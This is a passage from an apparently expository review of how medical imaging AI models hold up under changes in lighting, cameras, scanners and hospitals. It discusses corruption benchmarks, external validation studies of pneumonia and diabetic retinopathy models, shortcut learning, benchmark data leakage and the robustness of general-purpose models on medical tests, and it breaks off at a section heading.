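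Nedaei and colleagues adapted the method to phone photographs of teeth. Their version leaves out blue gloves and the dark parts of the mouth when it computes the averages. This step helped their network find and outline teeth slightly better on all the measures they compared. But the task was to locate and number teeth, and a correction that helps with outlines could still distort the colours needed for a diagnosis.

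Developers of skin models have relied on such corrections for years. Goyal, Knackstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Classification for Diagnosis of Skin Cancer*, observed that the dermoscopic datasets of the time (pictures taken through a lit magnifier held against the skin) came from high-resolution cameras in very good light, and that models trained on them did worse on phone pictures taken in different light and from different distances. They recommended Shades of Gray, a variant of grey-world that gives brighter pixels more weight. Many of the phone systems for inflammatory skin disease in the review *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) also process their pictures heavily to reduce the effect of lighting.

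### Experiments on skin photographs

An early robustness experiment on skin models varied noise and blur but not lighting. Mishra, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow*, trained a network to sort photographs, most of them from volunteers in East Asia, into ten types of skin complaint. The network classified 86.9% of clean pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 68.3% when the team changed up to 5% of the pixels to black or white, and to 74.9% when they blurred the pictures.

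Training the network on noisy pictures raised its accuracy on noisy pictures by about 13 points, to 80.9%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by about 11 points, to 75.6%. This training would therefore help only a clinic where most pictures were noisy.

The original network's accuracy dropped most on SD-198, a different collection of photographs from users, where it was only 32%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Light and other differences between the collections may explain some of the gap between this result and those for noise and blur, but part of the drop is due to a labelling shift. The two collections used different disease categories, which a dermatologist had to match by hand, and some matches were loose. For example, the class for pale patches of skin included Beau's lines, which are grooves in the nails. The experiment can't show how much of the drop this shift caused.

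Newer experiments do vary the light, but they measure skin colour rather than diagnosis. *True to Tone?* (2026) tests how faithfully virtual human faces reproduce the skin tone of people in photographs. It measures error by the individual typology angle, a number for skin tone computed from how light and how yellow the skin looks. The median error was 8.3 under the best of three lighting set-ups, 19.8 under another and 25.1 under frontal light. The error for the lightest skin tones was about the same under all three, but for the darkest group the median rose from 11.4 under the best lighting to 53.9 under frontal light. A single test under good lighting would have missed most of this difference between groups.

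*Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) compares several ways of estimating skin colour from pixels. It uses computer-generated images, so that the lighting can change while the skin and the lesion stay the same. Methods that sample patches of the image had large errors that depended on the lighting, while a method that first separated the skin from the lesion was the most consistent. Common dermatology datasets don't include measured skin colour, so researchers checking a model for fairness often estimate it from the pictures before they compare accuracy between groups. If bad light makes the estimate wrong, they may put patients in the wrong group and misjudge which group gets less accurate diagnoses.

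A full test of a diagnostic phone system would have to vary light, phone and skin tone together, which takes many photographs. *SKINOPATHY AI* (2026), a proposal for screening eyes with a phone, lists four kinds of lighting, three classes of phone and six skin types, which makes 72 combinations before counting age and contact lenses. One part of the plan calls for 150 photographs, about two per combination. Researchers could use these to estimate the average effect of low light, but they could hardly tell whether a cheap phone in low light does especially badly on dark skin.

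### Corruption tests across many kinds of image

Other types of medical imaging have problems similar to bad lighting. The quality of an X-ray image depends on how many X-ray photons reach the detector. Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise relative to the signal, and software then adjusts the brightness curve before anyone sees the image. In pathology, the microscope lamp, the scanner and the dye used to stain the tissue all affect brightness and colour. An endoscope has its lamp at the tip, so nearby tissue can be overexposed while the far end of the passage stays dark, and wet surfaces produce white reflections.

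Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built *MedMNIST-C*, a benchmark that covers many of these faults, although not those of endoscopy. They took 12 public datasets, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, dermoscopic pictures and fundus photographs, and corrupted the test images in ways that can occur with each kind of image, such as air bubbles on a tissue slide or poor focus in a fundus photograph. They applied each corruption at five levels of severity. They trained five standard network designs on clean images and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common diagnoses don't dominate the score.

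| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |

DenseNet121 ranked second on clean images and fourth on corrupted ones. ViT-B/16, a transformer (a design that compares all parts of an image with one another), rose from the middle of the ranking to first. Developers who chose a network by its score on clean images would have picked VGG16, which lost twice as many points as the transformer when the images were corrupted.

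The transformer's advantage was smaller for image faults that resemble poor lighting. Di Salvo and colleagues express each network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. The transformer's figure was 50% for noise but 80% for changes of brightness, contrast and colour, hardly better than VGG16's 84%.

The fundus part of the benchmark darkens the photographs and lowers their contrast, but it never brightens them, and it applies each change to the whole picture. It therefore doesn't include overexposed patches like the one in the worked example. A model could do well on this benchmark and still miss haemorrhages in clinics where stray light leaks in beside the camera.

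Di Salvo and colleagues also tested *augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images so that the network learns to handle such changes. Without it, a small network had an average AUROC of 0.841 on the corrupted images. When they trained it with the same corruptions used in the test, the AUROC rose to 0.933. This figure is optimistic, because a clinic may produce faults that nobody anticipated during training. They therefore repeated the experiment, each time leaving one family of corruptions, such as all colour changes, out of training and testing the network on that family. The AUROC then rose only to 0.881. RandAugment, a general method not designed for medical images, reached 0.880.

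Most of the advantage of the medical corruptions over the general method, RandAugment, thus came from training on the same faults that appeared in the test. For fundus photographs, the gain was 0.085 when the model had trained on the test's corruptions. When it had not, the gain was 0.032, the same as with RandAugment. Dermoscopic pictures were an exception, with a gain of 0.068 even for unfamiliar corruptions, compared with 0.041 for RandAugment.

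### A retinal model that lost little

Corrupting images doesn't always lower a model's scores by much. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes an ordinary fundus photograph, generates approximations of other kinds of eye scan from it, and combines them all to reach a diagnosis. Its retinopathy grading scores fell by an average of 1.45% when images were blurred, 2.31% when they were sharpened and 1.88% when they were geometrically distorted. For a task with 20 categories of eye condition, the drops were 2.25%, 2.48% and 1.77%.

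These percentages are relative changes, averaged over several measures. The accuracy of retinopathy grading fell from 84.2% to between 82.5% and 83.1%, or roughly 40 to 65 more wrong grades on a test set of 3,759 photographs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is strongly robust to clinically relevant disturbances. Their results support this for disturbances as mild as the ones they tested, which did not include changes in lighting. Their blur filter preserves about 79% of the contrast at the centre of a spot three pixels wide, but only 16% for a single-pixel spot. The distortion included random rotation, which was already part of the network's training. They tested each disturbance at only one setting, so it is unclear whether stronger blur would lower the scores gradually or sharply.

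The result still differs sharply from that of the skin experiment. Both studies used a five-by-five-pixel blur filter, but accuracy fell by 12 points in Mishra and colleagues' study and by about one point in Zhang and colleagues'. The models, images and tasks all differed, so it isn't possible to say why the results did.

### What simulated damage leaves out

Researchers who test a model on degraded images usually degrade the whole test set or a random selection of it. In a clinic, some patients are much more likely than others to have a bad photograph. Diabetes can damage the nerves that widen the pupil, which makes some of the usual pupil-widening drops less effective, according to *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. Patients with cataracts also tend to have poor photographs. *The Assessment of Retinal Image Quality Using a Non-Mydriatic Fundus Camera* found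 that this is true even of patients who have had a cataract replaced with an artificial lens. It hypothesizes that the artificial lens reflects light back into the camera.

A test that darkens pictures at random can be too optimistic if patients with retinopathy are more likely to have bad photographs. Suppose that a model detects 90% of diseased eyes in good photographs and 60% in bad ones, and that a fifth of all photographs are bad. If the bad ones are spread evenly, sensitivity is 84%. If 40% of the photographs of patients with retinopathy are bad because these patients have more trouble with their pupils, sensitivity falls to 78%, even with the same model and the same overall share of bad photographs. A model could also learn to treat darkness as a sign of disease. Random darkening removes the link between the two, so the test wouldn't reproduce the clinic's conditions.

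Simulations also alter photographs that have already been taken. A good photograph darkened on a computer keeps its low noise, whereas a camera that receives too little light records a noisy picture. A narrow pupil makes the picture both dark and blurred, so tests of one fault at a time may miss the combined effect. Cameras also differ in colour. In the comparison of five handheld devices, one camera gave the retina a pink tone and another a red one, and changing the overall brightness of an image doesn't reproduce either tone.

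In a clinic, staff can retake a picture, and quality checks reject some pictures before the model grades them. A corruption test normally includes neither the staff nor the checks. In one respect this makes the test harsher than a clinic, where a nurse might notice glare and close the blinds. One team in the review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* used a light-tight fabric to keep out room light.

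### Generating the same patient on another scanner

If simple changes in brightness and blur poorly imitate real differences between images, a network might learn a better imitation from real images. Stammel and colleagues tried this in May 2026. Their chest X-ray models had done worse on new scanners when transferred in one direction and better in the other, and they wanted to know whether a synthetic test could have predicted those changes.

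The researchers trained a generative network on X-rays labelled with the type of scanner and the patient's recorded sex. The network compressed each real X-ray into numbers that represented the patient's anatomy. The researchers then changed the scanner label and had the network rebuild the image from the same numbers. The result was a *counterfactual image*, an estimate of how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on the other scanner. For comparison, they applied five classical perturbations to the original X-rays: changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (the brightness curve), and blur.

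They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers and, for each, compared the change in performance on the synthetic images with the change on real images from the other scanner. The correlation between the two changes was 0.93 with counterfactual images and 0.30 with the best of the classical perturbations. The counterfactual test also correctly predicted the direction of the change for every classifier, including those that improved on the other scanner.

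The classical tests may have done poorly partly because the classifiers had been trained with similar changes of colour and blur. A network trained on brightness changes will pass a brightness test regardless of how well it performs on a new scanner.

The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat. Half of the classifiers moved to a scanner where performance fell and half to one where it rose, so a test could show a high correlation just by getting these two directions right. The method scored lower, 0.49, on a measure of how well it ranked the classifiers, though the best classical test scored only 0.13. Where performance fell, the counterfactual prediction missed the real change in average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that summarises positive predictive value over all thresholds) by 0.017 on average, while the classical tests missed it by at least 0.041. Where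 performance rose, simple blur did about as well as the counterfactual images, with errors of 0.031 and 0.032 respectively.

For classifying breast density on mammograms, the correlation was 0.69. The counterfactual test predicted the right direction in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the drop, especially for one scanner. On another scanner, where all the errors were small, the classical tests came slightly closer. So the method looks more useful for identifying which scanner will cause trouble than for predicting the accuracy a hospital will get.

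The method also needs examples of the change it is meant to imitate. Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from the target scanners, but without using the diagnoses. A hospital could therefore use the method before it had a reference standard for its new machine, but only after somebody had collected images from that type of machine. Room light is a further difficulty because image files routinely record the scanner or camera but rarely the lighting. Anyone who wanted to generate badly lit fundus photographs this way would first have to take many of them and write down the lighting.

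## Tests on images from other hospitals and cameras

Hospital archives hold many images with real glare, blur and unfamiliar scanners, so researchers can also test a model without simulating these problems. In this kind of external validation, they run a finished model on stored images from elsewhere and calculate the drop, which is the difference between its score on those images and its score on held-out images from the hospital that supplied its training data.

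When a model scores lower on images from another hospital, the test alone doesn't show whether the drop comes from that hospital's scanner, patients or labels, or from a shortcut that had inflated the model's score at the original hospital. If researchers pick a new threshold for each hospital, they hide errors that a model with a fixed threshold would make in use, and if they remove unreadable images before the test, they hide other errors.

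### Pneumonia on X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first such test of deep learning in radiology. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

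Researchers trained the same network design three times, once on images from NIH, once on images from Mount Sinai and once on images from both. They then measured each network's AUROC on images that had not been used to train it.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
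| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did clearly worse at the other hospital. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but those drops were not statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that performance held, because Indiana had just 39 images with pneumonia. The Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.046 there. The NIH network's score fell only slightly more at Mount Sinai, by 0.055, but that drop was highly significant, in a test with thousands of pneumonia images.

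The network trained on both hospitals did about as well on each hospital's images as the network trained on that hospital alone. Its AUROC on the pooled test was higher, at 0.931, because the AUROC compares every image with pneumonia to every image without it, including images from different hospitals. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from NIH. A model could get most of these comparisons right by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the lungs, and it scored 0.861.

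A network can only use this rule if it can recognise the hospital. The team trained another network to do that, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token probably wouldn't have stopped a network from recognising the hospital, because when the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

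The problem also existed within one hospital. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked at the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could learn to recognise the department instead of the disease.

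To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both hospitals pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
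| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, the home and Indiana scores almost matched. As the hospital became more predictive, the home score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall. This is much stronger evidence for a shortcut than a drop alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and kept the rest the same. The individual Indiana scores are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the lowest is 0.552 to 0.730), so the evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker than the evidence that it inflated their scores at home.

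The hospital shortcut can't explain every drop in performance in the study. A network trained only on NIH images couldn't have learned to use differences between hospitals, yet it still did worse on Mount Sinai images. Labeling may be part of the reason, since Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients.

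The network with the largest drop can still have the highest score at the new hospital. The network trained on images from both hospitals dropped the most, from 0.931 to 0.815, but it also had the highest Indiana score of the three. The uncertainty is too large to be sure that it was better. Still, an Indiana clinic that chose the network with the smallest drop would have rejected the one with the best local result.

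The networks were also poorly calibrated on images from the other hospital, a problem that AUROC does not measure. A calibration slope of 1 would mean that predicted risk rose in step with the observed frequency of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found a slope of 10.4 when the NIH network scored Mount Sinai images, and 0.047 when the Mount Sinai network scored NIH images. They avoided the consequences by choosing a new threshold for each test set to keep sensitivity at about 95%. A fixed model keeps its old threshold, so its errors at a new hospital could be much worse than its AUROC suggests.

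External tests can also miss a shortcut that works at other hospitals too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube instead. It could then score well at any hospital that treats the condition, but it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

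### Seven retinal products on veterans' photographs

Zech and colleagues built their networks for research. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested products that already had regulatory approval or were in clinical use. They invited 23 companies, and five supplied seven algorithms on condition of anonymity. Each company delivered its locked software on a workstation, and the researchers ran it offline. The photographs, all new to the algorithms, came from 34,901 screening visits by 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018.

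The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the original human grades. These figures are far below the 97.5% and 93.4% that Gulshan and colleagues reported at their screening threshold, but the task was different. The veterans' health system refers patients with any retinopathy, even a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and the test also counted visits with unreadable photographs as needing a referral. Of the 8,465 visits that should have led to a referral, 46% had unreadable photographs, 39% showed mild retinopathy, and only 15% showed moderate retinopathy or worse. An algorithm could therefore have low sensitivity mainly because it disagreed with the graders about which photographs were readable.

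Specialists regraded the photographs from 735 visits for a fairer comparison. The original human graders had missed no cases of moderate or worse retinopathy in the readable photographs. Three of the seven algorithms did about as well, but three others found significantly fewer cases. One algorithm missed 25.6% of the patients with proliferative retinopathy, who are at the greatest risk of losing their sight. All seven had received the same photographs, so the poor results can't be due to the photographs alone. A buyer therefore can't treat a good external result for one product as evidence about another.

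The study can't show how far each product's accuracy fell from its earlier scores, because the companies are anonymous and those scores can't be looked up. Only a few companies took part, and the 18 that supplied nothing may have had better or worse products.

The comparison between the two cities is more relevant to image quality. Both used the same model of camera, but staff in Atlanta gave every patient pupil-widening drops, while staff in Seattle did not routinely use them. Graders found 2.5% of visits unreadable in Atlanta and 16.2% in Seattle. The algorithms' negative predictive values ranged from 90.7% to 98.1% in Atlanta and from 77.6% to 90.7% in Seattle. The drops probably explain much of these differences, but Atlanta's technicians also had extensive training and retook poor pictures. In addition, about half of the Atlanta patients were African American, compared with 12% in Seattle,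 and differences in the pigment at the back of the eye can affect photographs.

Positive predictive value was lower in Atlanta, which Lee and colleagues attribute to less retinopathy there (14.8% of visits, against 30.0% in Seattle). But those percentages include visits with unreadable photographs. Graders saw retinopathy at 12.3% of visits in Atlanta and 13.7% in Seattle, so most of the apparent difference in disease came from the unreadable photographs.

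### Tests with undilated pupils in India

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, ran a similar comparison before choosing an algorithm for a public clinic in Punjab. They photographed 500 eyes of 250 people with diabetes, using a low-cost camera without eye drops. Of the five companies they invited, one declined and another, whose product had FDA approval, withdrew after an interim analysis showed low specificity.

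For the other three algorithms, the abstract gives a sensitivity range of 60% to 80%, but the discussion gives 59.7% to 97.7%. The study's totals support the wider range. One algorithm flagged 446 of the 500 eyes. If its sensitivity was 97.7% and its specificity 14.3%, it correctly classified 130 of the 133 diseased eyes and 50 of the 351 healthy ones, which matches the reported accuracy of 37.2%. Flagging almost every eye misses very little disease, but it saves the specialists hardly any work. The team chose another algorithm, with 68.4% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity.

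The company then retrained that algorithm, and the team used it on 343 patients at a community health centre. Duggal and colleagues report that sensitivity for any retinopathy rose to 99.6% and specificity fell to 64.7%. But by their own counts, the algorithm found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the specialists in 189, so it can't have detected more than about 66% of the diseased eyes. The counts fit if the two percentages were swapped, which would make the sensitivity 64.7% and the specificity 99.6%. In that case, retraining left the sensitivity about the same.

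Duggal and colleagues report that 26% of images were ungradable at one stage, which they blame on uncontrolled lighting and power problems. They set up dark rooms with sealed windows, where patients waited at least two minutes for their pupils to widen, and improved the equipment and seating. The share of gradable images rose to 95.6%. Because several things changed at once, it is not clear how much of the improvement came from the dark rooms.

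At the health centre, the algorithm's own quality check rejected only four eyes in total, whereas human graders judged 50 ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts. The algorithm therefore graded nearly all the photographs that the human graders couldn't read. The system in Brant and colleagues' audit rejected more photographs than human graders did. A clinic that changes products may therefore go from too few rejections to too many, or the reverse.

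*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial model under even harder conditions. Field workers with little training went from house to house in 20 areas of India and photographed people's eyes with a handheld camera, without using drops to widen the pupils. The team ran the model on photographs of 20,489 of these eyes. The model's developers had used photographs taken through widened pupils, although the maker sells it for use with this handheld camera and without widening the pupils.

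The model detected 62.7% of the eyes with referable retinopathy, and 29.6% of the eyes it classified as referable had the condition. Some of the eyes it missed would still have been referred because it classified them as ungradable. When Nunez do Rio and colleagues counted both referable and ungradable eyes as referrals, sensitivity was 72.1% and specificity was 85.6%. Results varied widely between areas, and at some sites more than 30% of eyes were ungradable.

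Part of this gap comes from how the test was run and from the photographs themselves. The graders could use every photograph of an eye, while the model received only those centred on the macula, as its instructions require. The photographs were also hard to grade. On referable disease, two human graders agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's kappa with the final grades was 0.47. With photographs like these, even a model as good as one of the graders would have scored much worse than the 2016 model did on its benchmark.

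### Tests in which performance held

Models do not always lose accuracy on other cameras. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm on 19,408 photographs of 4,852 people from Thailand's national screening programme. They describe it as the algorithm that Gulshan and colleagues reported in 2016. The photographs came from eight camera set-ups with resolutions of 2 to 18 megapixels, none of which needed pupil-dilating drops. The sensitivity and specificity in this table are for gradable photographs only.

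| Camera | Megapixels | Ungradable | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowa Nonmyd | 2 | 42.9% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Kowa Nonmyd α-DIII | 8 | 19.3% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 10 | 15.4% | 97.9% | 93.7% |
| Kowa Nonmyd WX | 12 | 5.8% | 89.7% | 97.0% |
| Kowa VX 10 α | 12.3 | 13.9% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| Kowa VX 20 | 15 | 11.5% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 16 | 28.3% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
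| Nidek AFC 210 | 18 | 21.8% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

The model did well on gradable photographs from every camera. Its lowest sensitivity was 89.7% (confidence interval 75.8% to 97.1%), with the camera that had the fewest ungradable photographs. Resolution had no obvious effect, as sensitivity was higher with the 2-megapixel camera than with the 15-megapixel one.

The share of ungradable photographs varied far more between cameras than accuracy did, from about 6% to 43%. The cameras may not be the only reason, because they were used on different patients, and people with ungradable photographs were on average eight years older than the others. Srinivasan and colleagues also classed a patient as ungradable if either eye was, which raises the percentages. Still, a hospital that compared the cameras only on accuracy would miss the large difference in ungradable photographs.

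Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the model beat Thailand's regional human graders on sensitivity, specificity and kappa with every camera. Their figures for readable photographs support this only for sensitivity. The graders found between 43.6% and 85.6% of the cases, depending on the camera, and the model found more with every camera. But the graders had higher specificity than the model on five of the eight cameras. The model referred more patients than the graders did, both correctly and incorrectly.

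Large tests have also given good results. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues reported 91.3% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity over more than 100,000 consecutive visits by people with diabetes in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (2019). Duggal and colleagues list this among the studies that process or leave out poorer images, which would make the result better than a clinic should expect. Zech and colleagues note that a retinal model by Ting and colleagues had AUROCs from 0.889 to 0.983 on images from different outside hospital systems. Testing the model on images from only one of those systems could have given a result at either end of that range.

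A model can even score higher on external images than on images from its own source. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a network for detecting pneumonia in children. Its AUROC was 5% to 11% higher on an outside collection from the World Health Organization than on held-out images from its own source. The researchers traced the difference to the labels. Human readers had agreed with each other on more of the outside images, so that collection contained fewer doubtful cases. Depending on how difficult its images are, an external test can hide a model's weaknesses or make a good model look bad.

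### Dividing a drop between scanner and labels

The right remedy for a drop in performance depends on its cause. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the drop for networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They scored the outlines mainly with the Dice score, which is 0% if the network's outline and the expert's don't overlap and 100% if they are identical.

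Their method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and were originally a way to share out the winnings of a team. In an invented example, a network loses 15 points of Dice score at a new hospital. If only the scanner had changed, it would have lost 6 points, and if only the labelling had changed, 4 points. These add up to 10, because the two changes do more damage together than separately. The cost of the scanner therefore depends on the order. It is 6 points if the scanner changes first, but 11 (15 minus 4) if the labelling has already changed. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

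scanner's share = ½ × 6 + ½ × (15 − 4) = 8.5 points

labelling's share = ½ × 4 + ½ × (15 − 6) = 6.5 points

The two shares always add up to the whole drop. If there are more than two possible causes, the method averages over every order in which they could change.

The 6 and the 4 are hard to find because a real hospital has its own scanner and its own experts, so nobody can observe the network with only one of them changed. Gordaliza and colleagues estimated them by reweighting the data they had. They trained other networks to tell whether a scan, or a scan together with its labels, came from the old setting or the new one. If the two settings supply equal numbers of scans and such a network gives a scan a 75% chance of coming from the new one, that kind of scan is three times as common in the new setting as in the old, so it counts three times in the average.

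The team tested the method on scans of 53 patients from four centres, which seven experts had outlined. When they trained a network on one expert's outlines and tested it on another's, labelling accounted for a 7.4% change in Dice score and image acquisition for 1.6%. When they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and labelling for 2.6%. Either labelling or acquisition can therefore have the larger effect, depending on how the training and test data differ.

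These averages come from widely varying results, with standard deviations of 8.9 points for the 7.4% and 9.1 points for the 6.5%, so the order could easily be reversed for a particular pair of experts or centres. The researchers also haven't yet checked the method on artificial data where the true shares are known. In the first experiment, they meant to change only the labelling. They attribute the small share for acquisition to other differences in the data, such as experts having outlined different patients, but it could also be an error of the method. The experiments covered only two causes, so differences between patients could be counted in either share. A hospital would also need labelled local scans to use the method.

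### When the outside images are not from outside

An external test is informative only if the model wasn't trained on the test images or others from the same source. This is difficult to guarantee for models trained on huge public collections. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined vision-language models for pathology, which answer written questions about scanned tissue slides. Many of the training sets and benchmarks for these models come from the same public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, yet developers often present benchmark scores as evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar cases.

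The archive gives every slide a code for the patient and the hospital, so the auditors could check for overlap between datasets. One widely used training set included 92.3% of the patients in one benchmark, 100% of those in another, and 83.1% of those in the test set published with it. A different dataset had separate training and test patients, but every test patient came from a hospital that had also supplied training slides. None of these tests met the definition of external validation.

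Sharing hospitals matters because slides carry traces of the laboratory that stained and scanned them. The auditors identified a slide's hospital using features from two existing pathology networks, with AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.980. Zech and colleagues had found the same weakness in X-rays, and other researchers later found that networks for detecting covid on X-rays had relied on hospital-specific markers.

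It is less clear how far leakage inflates the scores. The auditors ran one published model on a benchmark that included both patients from the model's training data and patients who were not in it.

| Questions | Patients seen in training | Patients not seen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% (78 questions) | 64.3% (14) | 7.5 points |
| Uterine cancer | 67.4% (190) | 61.1% (36) | 6.3 points |
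| Uterine and colon cancer | 65.9% (325) | 62.1% (58) | 3.8 points |
| Diagnosis | 64.8% (233) | 61.4% (44) | 3.4 points |

The model did better on familiar patients in all four groups, but the evidence is weak. With only 14 microscopy questions about unfamiliar patients, one more correct answer would have removed almost the whole difference. The groups are also not independent, since the third includes the second. The auditors call their estimate of the gap imprecise.

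The audit also notes that the highest published scores come from models whose training data overlapped heavily with the benchmark. That is true of the top model, which scored 89.6%, but overlap alone doesn't determine the score. A model with no shared patients scored 81.2%, almost as much as one with 92.3% overlap (82.5%), while another with 94.3% overlap scored only 46.5%. The audit does establish that these benchmarks can't show how a model would perform at a new hospital.

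### General-purpose models

Large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, might cope better with new hospitals than a retinal classifier because they have learned from far more varied data. They also do very well on medical benchmarks. Gu (2025) stress-tested such models, and Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The first version covered six leading models and six widely used benchmarks, according to *The illusion of readiness* (2025), a summary on the patient-safety website pslhub.

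The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed essential input such as the image. They also changed their answers after trivial changes to the wording, and gave convincing but faulty reasoning. A question about an X-ray can usually be answered partly from its text. If the text describes an elderly smoker who is losing weight and coughing blood, lung cancer is a good guess even without the picture. The text is then a shortcut, like the printed mark, because it lets a model score higher without reading the image. Doctors use the patient's history too, so guessing from the text isn't always a fault. But if a model can pass a benchmark without the images, passing it is poor evidence that the model can read them.

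The first version of the test dates from September 2025, when GPT-5 was new, so the models it tested are now more than a year old. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but the problem with the benchmarks would remain, because a better model can guess from the text at least as well. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM (2026)* makes a related criticism of medical licensing exams. Language models get nearly perfect marks on them, but the exams don't reflect the complexity and variety of clinical work, which includes writing notes and explaining things to patients.

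Models can also do worse when ordinary people use them. Bean and colleagues' *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports that chatbots given written descriptions of medical problems named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. When members of the public used the same chatbots, they identified a relevant condition in only about a third of cases, no better than people without them. The models' knowledge was the same in both tests, but a layperson may leave out an important symptom or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. A benchmark that supplies a complete description doesn't test how people use the chatbot, just as a retinal benchmark that supplies the images doesn't test how the photographs are taken.

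Tests on real clinical data don't always expose a weakness, however. In a study published in Science in April 2026, a language model diagnosed real emergency patients from their records and compared favourably with physicians. This is better evidence than an exam, because emergency records are often incomplete and untidy. But clinicians had already examined the patients and written down what they considered important, whereas a screening model has to work from the photograph itself.

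## What observers found in working clinics

The tests on stored images started after the photographs had been taken. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in Thailand photograph patients' eyes, submit the pictures to Google's retinal model and deal with the results.

Eleven clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai took part. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team visited them regularly over eight months, observed the screenings and interviewed the nurses. A separate study measured the model's accuracy in the same clinics, on patients who had consented.

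Experientia's *Google Health’s human-centred observational study on AI’s real-world problems* lists six of the paper's seven authors as Google staff. The nurses were therefore talking to employees of the company that built the system, and some may have softened their complaints. If anything, this makes the paper's criticisms more credible and its praise somewhat less so.

### Screening before the model arrived

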